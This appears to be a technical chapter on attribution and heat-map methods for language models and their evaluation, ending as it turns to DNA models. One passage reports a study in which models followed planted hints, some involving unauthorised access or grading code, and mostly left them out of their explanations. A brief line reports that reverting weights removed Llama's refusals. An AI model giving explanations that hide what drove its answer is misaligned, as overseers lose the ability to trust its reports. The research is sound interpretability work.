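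Researchers can start with LRP to attribute an output to parts of the model, since relevance passes through every internal unit on its way to the words. Achtibat and colleagues used it on Phi-1.5, a small language model that completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One unit in the 17th layer stood out, and the sentences that activated it most were about cold weather. When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified another unit connected with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". The changed output is direct evidence of what the units do, which a heat map alone can't provide.

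Scores from gradients or LRP can still pick out the wrong parts. One can check a part directly by running the model on two inputs, say with "officers" and with "officer", copying that part's state from the second run into the first, and seeing whether the verb changes. This takes a separate run for every part. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead train a ranking of all the parts at once. At each training step, they keep a random number of the highest-ranked parts, replace the rest with their states from the other input, and adjust the ranking to preserve the model's original answer. On a public benchmark for this task, their method averaged 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry, and in their own comparison it beat AttnLRP and integrated gradients.

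They applied the same idea to the weights of Llama 3.1 to find which changes during training had made it refuse requests. Returning 1 percent of the weights to their earlier values removed the refusals, and the model kept its other abilities.

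## Heat maps for text that the model generated

Choosing between "smile" and "smiles" is a single prediction. A chatbot's answer consists of hundreds of predictions, and the model makes each one after reading the user's prompt and everything it has written so far. If the prompt is $x$ and the answer consists of the tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

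Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so an attribution method can assign relevance to the model's own words.

Suppose a user writes, "Tickets cost 12 dollars each. Ana buys 3 tickets. She pays with 50 dollars. How much change does she get?" The model answers, "The tickets cost 36 dollars. 50 − 36 = 14. Ana gets 14 dollars back." To write the last "14", the model only needs to copy the result of the equation before it. A heat map for that token may therefore colour the equation deep red and leave the user's 12, 3 and 50 pale. Such a map can be faithful to that one prediction without showing which of the user's numbers the answer depends on.

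### Tracing influence back to the prompt

Walker and Ewetz (2025) describe the usual workaround, which they call row attribution, in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. It applies an ordinary attribution method to each token of the output being explained, discards the relevance that falls on generated text, and adds up the relevance that falls on the prompt. For Ana's change, this discards nearly all the relevance.

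Their own method, CAGE, keeps the relevance on generated text and uses it to trace influence further back. For each piece of generated text, CAGE scores everything that came before it, sets negative scores to zero, and divides the others by their sum. Each piece then has a total influence of 1 to divide among its predecessors. CAGE can do this for tokens, but Walker and Ewetz mostly used whole sentences to save computation. With invented shares, the ticket example might look like this:

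| Sentence the model wrote | Price (12) | Number (3) | Payment (50) | "36 dollars" | "50 − 36 = 14" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tickets cost 36 dollars. | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – | – |
| 50 − 36 = 14. | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Ana gets 14 dollars back. | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Row attribution for the last sentence gives 0.1 to the payment and nothing to the price or the number of tickets. CAGE multiplies the shares along each path back to the prompt and adds up the paths. The price reaches the last sentence through both earlier ones, so it gets $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.225$, and so does the number of tickets. The payment gets $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. If $A$ is the matrix of direct shares, the matrix of total influence is

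$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A$ covers direct influence, $A^2$ covers influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The sum ends after finitely many terms because no sentence can influence an earlier one.

These steps lose some information. A sentence in the prompt that made the answer less likely gets zero instead of a negative score. The prompt's shares also add up to 1 for every generated sentence, so the map doesn't show whether the model relied heavily on the prompt or mostly on what it learned in training. Multiplying shares between sentences can also credit the wrong facts. For example, if the model had written "The tickets cost 36 dollars and the show starts at eight", the user's sentence about the starting time would get some credit for Ana's change.

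When Walker and Ewetz tried CAGE without these restrictions, allowing negative scores and skipping the division, some values grew enormously, signs flipped back and forth, and important sentences lost their relevance. The restrictions therefore keep the calculation stable, but they don't show that negative influence is unimportant.

### How CAGE compared with row attribution

Walker and Ewetz compared the two approaches on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They used three sets of tasks:

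- MorehopQA asks questions that take several steps. One question asks how many letters lie between the first and last letters of a film director's first name, so the model has to find the director, Martha Coolidge, before it can count.
- Facts gives the model nine claims from Wikipedia and asks it to list three. The researchers explained two of the three.
- Math consists of word problems with the filler "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences.

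The researchers combined CAGE with five ordinary attribution methods, including integrated gradients and removing one sentence at a time. In the main test, they deleted sentences from the prompt and measured the probability that the model still assigned to its original output. On MorehopQA and Facts, CAGE beat row attribution in all 40 comparisons for the two larger models (five methods, two models, two datasets and two ways of scoring the deletions). The average gain was 11 percent and the largest was 30 percent. CAGE also won all 40 comparisons on Math, by 16 percent on average.

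The 40 wins are not independent, since they reuse the same questions and models. Some are also tiny, such as a score on Facts that improved from 0.185 to 0.184, where lower is better. The underlying method often mattered more than the choice between CAGE and row attribution. For the larger Llama model on MorehopQA, CAGE improved the integrated gradients score from 0.474 to 0.412, but sentence removal scored 0.341 even with row attribution, and 0.307 with CAGE.

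On Math, the researchers also checked whether each real sentence received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the relevance. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. With sentence removal on the larger Llama model, the proportion of sentences in that range rose from 0.262 to 0.437. This check is closer to a test of plausibility, because it assumes that the model needed every real sentence about equally.

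Other researchers have extended the idea of tracing influence in steps. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) introduces FlashTrace, a much faster method for long chains of reasoning, and reports that tracing even one step back through the reasoning makes the maps more faithful. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence across the turns of a conversation, where an answer may rest on a summary that the model wrote several turns earlier. On 685 conversations, methods that analyzed the whole transcript at once found 11 to 38 percent of the original sources, depending on the model, while tracing turn by turn found 82 to 94 percent.

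*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) measures the links between reasoning steps by deleting one step at a time. A single run of the model after each deletion shows how the probability of every later step changes. The resulting maps did better in deletion tests than a model's answers when asked which steps mattered.

### Turning a whole answer into one number

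One can also explain the whole answer at once, instead of tracing the last "14" back through the earlier lines. The user's 12 and 3 then get credit for helping the model write "36". But an attribution method needs a single number to explain, so the answer's text must first be turned into one. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls a rule for doing this a scalarizer and compares six of them.

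Their method, MExGen, explains summaries and answers based on a source text by removing parts of the source. It starts with large units, such as sentences, and then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. This saves many runs of the model on a long article. If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen can use the average log probability of the original answer, given an altered source $x'$:

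$$S(x') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x', y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Companies often give users only the text of an answer. In that case, MExGen has the model generate a new answer from the altered source and measures how similar it is to the original answer.

The formula keeps the original answer in place, so even if the ticket price is missing from the prompt, the final "14" remains easy to predict from "50 − 36 = 14". The price gets credit only for the earlier "36". If the model generates a new answer instead, it may write that the price is missing, and every later line changes too. Generating a new answer therefore includes influence that passes through intermediate text, which CAGE has to trace, but it gives one score for the whole answer and doesn't show which lines carried the influence.

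Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate their method with a text that says the singer Beyoncé was "born and raised in Houston". Asked where she was born, the model answers that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the words "and raised" in the text, it answers that she was born in Houston. Both answers give the same birthplace, but the similarity score in the illustration drops from 1.0 to 0.4, so "and raised" looks important. A scalarizer that only checked for the word "Houston" would give "and raised" no relevance. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) similarly points out that tests based on the probability of the original response do not directly measure whether the model gets the task right.

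The choice of scalarizer changed the maps considerably. On news summaries, maps based on log probability had rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.58 with maps based on the five text-only scores. Maps based on some of the text-only scores agreed more closely with each other, with correlations of up to 0.95. In deletion tests, maps based on log probability did well even when the researchers judged them by a different score, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log probability when it is available. But of 88 people who work with language models and were shown the maps, 57 percent thought that a text-only score based on BERT explained the summary better, and 35 percent chose log probability.

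MExGen also did better than PartitionSHAP, an existing method based on Shapley values, on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. MExGen's simplest version, which removes one unit at a time, was nearly as good as the more elaborate ones.

The size of the units is another choice. Sarpong and Commey list candidates from word fragments to whole documents. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, prefer sentences because a single word is ambiguous without context, while a sentence expresses a complete thought. A sentence-level map is easier to read, but if a sentence contains both a price and a date, the map cannot show which one the model used.

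Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, explain the log probability of a whole response token by token and keep the negative scores that CAGE discards. They run the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which a marker replaces the tokens to be explained. They then pass the difference between the two results back through the network. Where ordinary gradients use the slope at one point, DeltaTrace divides the actual change in an operation's output by the actual change in its input:

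$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

Here $a_1$ and $h_1$ are the input and output of the operation in the original run, and $a_0$ and $h_0$ are the same quantities in the run with markers. As a result, the token scores add up to the measured change in log probability. In deletion tests on Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters, DeltaTrace scored best on 10 of 13 tasks by one measure, and FlashTrace scored best on the other three. On multi-step questions, DeltaTrace scored 0.070, FlashTrace 0.128 and AttnLRP 0.286 (lower is better). The test suits DeltaTrace because it measures the probability of the whole response, which is the quantity DeltaTrace explains.

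### Declaring the question

Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the researcher states which question they answer. An "attribution contract" specifies the number to explain, what stays fixed, which part of the output to explain, how the model generates text, and which features can receive relevance.

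In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive relevance, the map for "noir" mainly highlights "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. If only the prompt can receive relevance, the map highlights "black". Both maps are correct, but the first shows the influence of all the earlier text and the second shows only the influence of the prompt.

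Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading the first kind of map as if it were the second. Suppose a model's summary of a document contains a false statement, and the map mainly highlights the words the model wrote just before it. A misleading passage in the document may have led the model to write those words. An engineer who overlooks this might conclude that the document had nothing to do with the error and try to change how the model chooses its words.

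To measure how much this matters, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE, a small language model, as it answered 120 factual questions. On average, 29 percent of the relevance went to the model's own earlier tokens, 25 percent to the question, 10 percent to the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and 36 percent to formatting markers. The share for the model's own tokens is much smaller than in the ticket example, but these answers were at most 16 tokens long.

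When Nguyen kept the generated tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, the ranking of the prompt's tokens changed too. The new and earlier rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

Even switching from the probability of a token to its log probability changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.47. This is surprising, because a higher probability always means a higher log probability. But the gradients differ:

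$$\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$$

At any one input, the two gradients rank the features identically. But along the path that integrated gradients follows, using the probability gives more weight to points where the token is likely.

Nguyen's argument implies that row attribution, the method compared with CAGE, is a reasonable way to find which parts of the prompt helped directly, given what the model had already written. Walker and Ewetz call row attributions incomplete and often misleading, but the attributions are misleading only if the user wants to know where the answer originally came from. A fair test should therefore remove only features that can receive relevance, keep fixed whatever the contract keeps fixed, and measure the same number that the map explains.

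Nguyen also found a problem with the usual check on integrated gradients, which tests whether the scores add up to the change in output. Like Mixtral, OLMoE selects a few sub-networks for each token, and the selection can switch abruptly along the path from the baseline. Gradients miss these jumps. The typical error was 56 percent with 20 steps, 121 percent with 50 and 47 percent with 200, so adding steps did not reliably help. Keeping the selection fixed reduced the error to 17 percent with 200 steps. Even with the large errors, the rankings beat random ones on 91 percent of tokens in a deletion test, so a wrong total doesn't necessarily make the ranking useless.

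Nguyen tested only one attribution method, mostly on one model, so the exact percentages may differ for other methods and models. A contract makes clear what the heat map is meant to show, but it doesn't establish that the map shows it correctly.

### Using heat maps to correct written explanations

Users can also ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked two models to rank the parts of a source text by importance and compared the rankings with MExGen's. For Granite 3.3, a model with 8 billion parameters, removing the parts that MExGen ranked highest had about twice as much effect on news summaries as removing the parts that the model itself ranked highest. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3, the gap was small on one of the two datasets, 14.1 against 13.5.

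In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) used misleading hints to test whether a model's written explanations were faithful. They asked the model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again in a new conversation with a hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is C." If the model switched to the hinted answer, they asked it to explain its choice. Since the hint had changed the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. They collected 1,000 such cases for each of four kinds of hint, and a second language model judged whether the explanations acknowledged the hint. It agreed with human raters about 93 percent of the time.

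Their method first makes a heat map of the answer with a refinement of AttnLRP that also accounts for the positions of words. While the model writes its explanation, the method increases its attention to the parts of the question that the map highlights. If $A_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$ and $R_i$ is its relevance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the new weight is

$$A_i' = A_i + \alpha R_i$$

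The researchers changed the attention in only three layers, near where the model begins to settle on an answer. They chose the largest $\alpha$ that did not make the text repetitive, which was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of this model's explanations that acknowledged the hint. The open question asked for the reasons behind the choice, and the pointed question also asked the model to name any outside hint.

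| Hint | Open question | Open question with heat map | Pointed question | Pointed question with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer obtained by unauthorised access | 8.6 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 62.3 |
| Answer in machine-readable markup | 3.0 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Professor's opinion | 36.1 | 47.7 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| Answer in grading code | 2.8 | 10.7 | 24.5 | 25.8 |

The heat maps helped in every row, but for three of the four hints, asking a pointed question helped more. Even with the heat maps, most answers to the open question left out the hint. Qwen 2.5 gave similar results, with gains of 3 to 16 percentage points on the open question. A simpler check, which searched the explanations for telltale keywords, gave mostly matching results, but for Qwen and the grading code it showed a slight drop, from 20.9 to 19.6 percent.

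The source of the hint also mattered. Llama followed a taxi driver's hint about half as often as a professor's. When it followed the taxi driver's hint, it acknowledged the hint in 2.3 percent of explanations, compared with 21.2 percent for the professor's. The heat maps raised these figures to 13.0 and 43.8 percent.

When Alon and colleagues replaced their heat maps with attention rollout, the explanations improved less. This suggests that the relevance scores captured the hint's influence better than the attention weights did. But the test included only cases in which the hint had changed the answer, so it can't show whether the method also makes models attribute their answers to hints that had no effect.

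Other researchers build heat maps into the training of models that explain themselves. In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues feed the highlighted parts of the input to the model that writes the explanation. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* describes training models to prefer explanations that agree with attribution scores. If the scores are wrong, such training could teach a model to give wrong explanations that match its heat maps, and comparing the explanations with the heat maps would no longer reveal the error.

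## Testing word heat maps with deletions, planted words and human readers

A deletion test means little without a comparison. Suppose that removing the five reddest words of a film review lowers a model's confidence from 90 to 70 percent. If removing five random words does the same, the map is no better than a random choice. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore compares each map with random selections of the same number of words, and repeats the comparison with different ways of removing words.

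### The randomisation test

Basu and Chakraborty keep the highest-scored fifth of the tokens, remove the rest, and measure how much of the prediction survives. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its answer on the full text, $s(r)$ its score when only the chosen tokens $r$ remain, and $s(\emptyset)$ its score on an empty text. The share of the prediction that survives is

$$\mathrm{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

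In their example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and an empty text gets 0.50. A map based on attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Those two words alone score 0.72, which preserves 79 percent (0.22/0.28) of the full text's gain over the empty text. The researchers then draw 50 random sets of two words and calculate the same percentage for each. The map's win rate is the percentage of random sets it beats, so beating 46 of the 50 would give it a win rate of 92 percent. A worthless map would win about half the time.

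For a single text, even 92 percent is fairly weak evidence. The test's p-value, the probability that a random choice would do this well, is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random sets}}$$

which is 5/51 here, or about one in ten. Basu and Chakraborty used 500 texts per task, so a steady advantage would still show up.

They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: rating short film reviews (SST-2), rating long ones (IMDB), judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and sorting news by topic (AG News). They also used reviews and other opinions in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. They made the maps with two methods, gradients and attention weights averaged over all layers and heads. They did not test LRP, and they left out integrated gradients for the larger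 models because it needed too much memory.

### Why the way of removing words matters

Deleting four fifths of a review leaves something like "gorgeous seductive", and the model's output may change just because such text is unlike its training data. Deletion tests on DNA models have the same problem. Basu and Chakraborty instead filled the gaps with passages from other texts in the same dataset, after screening out words that give away the label. The result looks more like ordinary text, but the inserted passages can themselves shift the model's output.

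The table shows the win rates of the attention maps, in percent, on one task with short texts and one with long texts.

| Model | e-SNLI, deleted | e-SNLI, filled | IMDB, deleted | IMDB, filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 44.0 | 38.3 |
| LFM2 | 66.6 | 65.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 86.4 | 42.6 | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.2 | 74.0 | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
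| Mistral | 71.1 | 67.5 | 83.8 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek | 63.7 | 65.5 | 84.6 | 80.5 |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the choice between deleting and filling changes the win rate by 44 percentage points, from very good to worse than chance. The win rate of gradient maps for the same model and task hardly changed (83.7 and 83.4 percent). The 44-point difference is an extreme case. Across the three tasks with short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in 14 of 21 comparisons, but the median difference was only 1.7 points and the second largest was 11.

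On the long reviews, filling the gaps gave higher win rates for four of the seven models, in two cases by more than 20 points. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that this is because deleting most of a long review damages it severely, while filling the gaps preserves its length. Their explanation is plausible, since deletion may leave up to 100 disconnected tokens, but they did not test it separately.

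The random sets of words leave holes too, so comparing a map with them cancels the damage that all the sets share, but not the damage that differs between them. A map that highlights whole phrases leaves more readable fragments than a random scatter of words, and could score better for that reason alone.

Replacing words with a marker for unknown words, a third way of removing them, changed the results even more. On 100 short reviews, GPT-2's attention maps had a win rate of 12.9 percent with markers and 59.8 percent with deletion. The researchers don't use markers in their main tests of such models because markers make the output degenerate.

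They recommend reporting both deletion and filling results, and trusting a map more when the two agree, as they do for Qwen on e-SNLI. They also looked at four short reviews in which Llama 3.1's gradient map highlighted words such as "a" but not the adjectives. These maps had a win rate of zero on both tests.

In 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, task and method, the map did worse than random words under deletion, and 14 of those 18 were gradient maps. But half of the 18 had win rates above 45 percent, which is too close to 50 to rule out chance. Results in other languages also varied widely. Under deletion, attention maps for Qwen in German beat random words 82.7 percent of the time, while those for GPT-2 in French did so only 15.8 percent of the time. The French figure needs checking, because a separate table in the paper gives 49.0 percent for what seems to be the same test.

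The wording of the prompt also mattered. GPT-2's gradient maps on e-SNLI had a win rate of 14.7 percent with one prompt and 68.6 percent with another. But with either prompt, GPT-2 chose the right one of three answers only about a third of the time, so these maps explain answers that were no more accurate than guessing.

The e-SNLI dataset includes words that people marked as reasons for the correct answer. For three models, Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between a map's overlap with these words and its win rate. This supports the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, although random variation in the win rates of single texts would also weaken any correlation.

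### A test that rewards colouring more words

Some researchers use a gentler test in which the heat map sets the odds that each word survives. A word with a score of 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of staying, and if it is dropped, zeros replace its vector. A measure called Soft-NS then rates the map highly if the model's output stays close to the original. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a map with higher scores overall keeps more words, which tends to preserve the output even if the map ranks the words badly.

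A model might keep its verdict on the review "A superb film overall" only if "superb" and at least one other word survive. Each word is kept with a probability equal to its score on the heat map. A sharp map that gives "superb" 0.9 and each of the other words 0.1 keeps 1.2 words on average and preserves the verdict 24 percent of the time. A flat map that gives every word 0.8 keeps 3.2 words on average and preserves it 79 percent of the time. The flat map therefore scores higher, even though it contains no information about which word matters.

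Huang and Chan correct this by raising all the scores in a map to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each map so that the average score of the $m$ words equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

This preserves the order of the words but makes every map keep the same number of words on average. With a target of one half, the scores in the example become:

| Map | Power | Score of "superb" | Score of each other word | Words kept on average | Verdict survives |
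|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 2 | 69% |
| Flat | 3.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 44% |

Now the sharp map wins. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results.

The flaw had a large effect on real data. When Llama 3.1 rated long film reviews, random maps kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132 on the uncorrected measure, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and scored 0.089. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, beat the random maps. It kept 62 words and scored 0.138. After the correction, random maps had the lowest average score over five datasets for both Llama and Mistral.

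The correction worked less well for the reverse test, which removes the highly scored words and rewards a large change in the output. On Llama, random maps still beat three of the eight real methods on average, and on short reviews with Mistral they beat all eight. Grad-ELLM had the best average on this test for both models, but on Llama it would have come fourth without a dataset of yes-or-no questions. ICE doesn't have the flaw that Huang and Chan found, because its random sets always contain as many words as the map's selection.

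### Planting words that must matter

None of these tests shows which words a map should have highlighted. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created data in which they knew the answer. They inserted meaningless, made-up tokens at random places in film reviews and Wikipedia comments, then set the label of each altered text by a rule. Chemists plant rules in molecular data for the same purpose.

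Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of rule. Under the single-token rule, one token sets the label to "negative" and another sets it to "positive". Under the context rule, these tokens count only if a third token is also present. Under the order rule, the label depends only on which of two tokens comes first. Adding the altered texts made each dataset 20 percent larger. For the context and order rules, the researchers also inserted a single token into some of the original texts without changing their labels, so that the presence of a planted token alone did not distinguish the altered texts.

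Because a model could ignore a planted rule, the researchers tested the models on texts in which only the planted tokens predicted the label. Models trained on the altered data got at least 99.7 percent of these texts right, while models trained on the original data got 50 percent. The models trained on altered data must therefore have used the planted tokens, so a faithful map should rank those tokens at the top.

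The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for short reviews of films. The LSTM is a recurrent network, an older design than BERT. LIME blanks out random sets of words and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, order | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
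| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The simplest method was almost perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it found only half of the tokens when the rule involved two tokens. Gradient times input did much better on the LSTM. Small choices also made a large difference. Averaging the entries of a word's gradient, instead of taking its length, lowered the share of tokens found on BERT from 99 percent to about 40 percent. On long reviews, integrated gradients found the single planted token 99 percent of the time with the token that hides words during training as the baseline, and 28 percent of the time with the padding token.

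Bastings and colleagues recommended using the length of the gradient to find such rules in BERT. This advice doesn't carry over to newer models, since the same kind of score barely beat chance on Llama 3.2 in Arras and colleagues' subject-verb test.

Gradients also did badly on BERT itself in Basu and Chakraborty's test, where none of the gradient maps for 500 short reviews did significantly better than random words. This may be partly due to their statistics. They compared each map with 100 random sets of words, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101. After their correction for running many tests at once, either at least 50 of the 500 maps count as significant or none does. It is also harder to beat random words on ordinary reviews than on texts with planted words, because several words in a review may indicate the same verdict and a random selection often includes one of them.

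Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, ran a planted-word test with LRP. They used ten-word sentences containing either "John" or "James", and trained a relative of BERT 200 times to tell the two kinds of sentence apart, with a different random seed each time. They compared the maps from 100 of these models, all of which classified every test sentence correctly. Only the name had high relevance in these maps, which were almost identical across models.

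In a second experiment, they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second group. The models still made no mistakes, but a heat map can't colour a missing word. The maps of these sentences were less consistent, with a correlation of about 0.7 between one model's map and the average of the others. They showed faint relevance at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. Someone who saw only the map could easily mistake those words for the reason for the model's decision.

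### How people read coloured words

People can also misread a faithful map. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 short reviews with the words shaded in red. For each review, the participants rated how important one of the words had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen the shades at random, so a word's colour was unrelated to its length or meaning.

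The colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, as it should, but other things affected them too. Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, perhaps because they have a larger coloured background. Strongly positive or negative words also got higher ratings, and words in longer sentences got lower ones. The ratings rose gradually during the session. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 points because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter, so they were rating how important it ought to be rather than how important it was to the model.

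Word length also affected the ratings in a German version with 25 people and in a third study, which used real scores from integrated gradients. In the third study, Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to predict which words people would overrate or underrate and colour them paler or darker. This removed the drift during the session but replaced one effect of word length with another. The other was to show the scores as a bar chart, which removed the effect of word length. Neither remedy fixed most of the other distortions.

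Readers may not like bars, however. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to sort 1,000 article abstracts by type of study, with help from a model and its attention weights. For systematic reviews, the experts rated a coloured background 2.58 out of 5 for usefulness and bars under the words 1.75. Bars also caused the most frustration. The model's predicted probability scored above 4. The low ratings for the highlighted words may be partly due to the attention weights themselves, since the researchers did not try another attribution method.

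The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems to readers. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the rating experiment with 100 people and 150 sentences from Wikipedia, and again found an effect of word length. In a phrase such as "New York", a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important than its own colour indicated. But a dark neighbour that was not part of the same phrase made the word seem less important.

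This was the pattern for random colours. When the colours were based on estimated Shapley values, the word to the right within a phrase had the clearer influence. It could push the rating up or down, so a designer can't cancel the effect with one fixed adjustment. Jacovi and colleagues question whether maps should show scores for single words. Colouring whole phrases might avoid the problem within a phrase, but they did not test this.

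Some researchers would replace the colours with sentences. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, compared an LRP map of the words with a written explanation of why a model had judged a product review to be fake. A language model wrote the explanations, and the researchers had instructed it to mention things people look for in a fake review, such as a lack of personal detail. The 166 participants found the texts easier to understand, more satisfying and more persuasive than the maps. But these results measure plausibility, and the texts had an advantage because the researchers designed them around people's expectations.

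### What experts can learn from a thousand maps

Experts may notice patterns that ordinary readers miss. In *Explaining Explanations*, Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues (2026) trained CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT, to tell news articles from opinion pieces, and made LRP maps of 1,000 articles. They ranked the words that received the most relevance and read some of the maps closely using discourse analysis, which studies how texts achieve their effects. The maps highlighted signs of reported speech and references to time in news articles, and expressive punctuation, judgemental adjectives and first-person pronouns in opinion pieces.

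A linguist who reads the heat maps can form hypotheses about which features the model uses. For example, the linguist may recognise highlighted commas and quotation marks, which look like noise to most people, as part of how journalists attribute statements to their sources. The linguist can also spot signs that the model relies on something unwanted, such as a columnist's name. Reading alone can't establish that the model used these features, because experts judge the maps by what they already know about the two genres. To test whether the model uses exclamation marks, for instance, one could replace them with full stops in opinion pieces and see whether the model's classifications change.

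Maps from one trained model also cannot show how models in general solve the task. For an earlier study of the same task, *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues trained CamemBERT 200 times on the same articles with different random seeds. The models were 93.1 to 96.6 percent accurate. For two short news texts, the correlations between different models' maps were only about 0.15 and 0.39, where 1 would mean identical maps. For one text about a parliamentary motion, two models' maps mainly highlighted punctuation and conjunctions, while a third model's map highlighted "parties", "government" and "the European Union". An expert could have written a convincing analysis of either pattern.

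The differences don't prove the maps were unfaithful, since the models may have learned to rely on different words. Bogaert and colleagues also built a much simpler classifier from 19 features of the text, such as the share of adjectives. It was 88.9 percent accurate and gave the same map every time they trained it. When they added features suggested by CamemBERT's maps, its accuracy rose, though not to CamemBERT's level. CamemBERT's maps had therefore identified real differences between news and opinion, even though the maps of a given article differed from model to model.

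## Reading protein binding sites from DNA: BPNet and its successors

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Almost every cell of an animal carries the same sequence, but a nerve cell and a liver cell use different genes. Proteins called transcription factors produce much of this difference by binding to DNA and turning genes up or down. According to *Dissection of core promoter syntax through single nucleotide resolution modeling*, the human genome encodes more than two thousand of these proteins, each of which binds a characteristic pattern of letters, called a motif. Many motifs are only six to ten letters long, so matches occur by chance all over the genome, and the protein binds only some of them. Researchers therefore measure binding in living cells. In ChIP-seq, they fix proteins to the DNA they are touching, break up the DNA, use an antibody to pull out the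 fragments that carry one particular protein, and count how many came from each place in the genome. ChIP-nexus adds an enzyme that trims each fragment until the protein blocks it, which locates the protein with nearly single-letter precision.

### From letters to a logo

A network that predicts binding needs the sequence as numbers. One-hot encoding represents A as (1, 0, 0, 0), C as (0, 1, 0, 0), G as (0, 0, 1, 0) and T as (0, 0, 0, 1), so a sequence of $L$ letters becomes a table with four rows and $L$ columns. Numbering the letters from 1 to 4 would be shorter, but it would make A artificially closer to C than to T.

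In silico mutagenesis replaces each letter with each of the three alternatives, one at a time, and records how the prediction changes. Suppose a model gives the sequence GTCAG a binding score of 2.0. A complete map takes 15 further predictions. The table shows invented changes in the score:

| New letter | G | T | C | A | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | −1.2 | −1.5 | – | +0.2 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.9 | – | −1.2 | +0.1 |
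| G | – | −1.2 | −1.5 | −0.6 | – |
| T | +0.1 | – | −0.9 | −1.2 | +0.3 |
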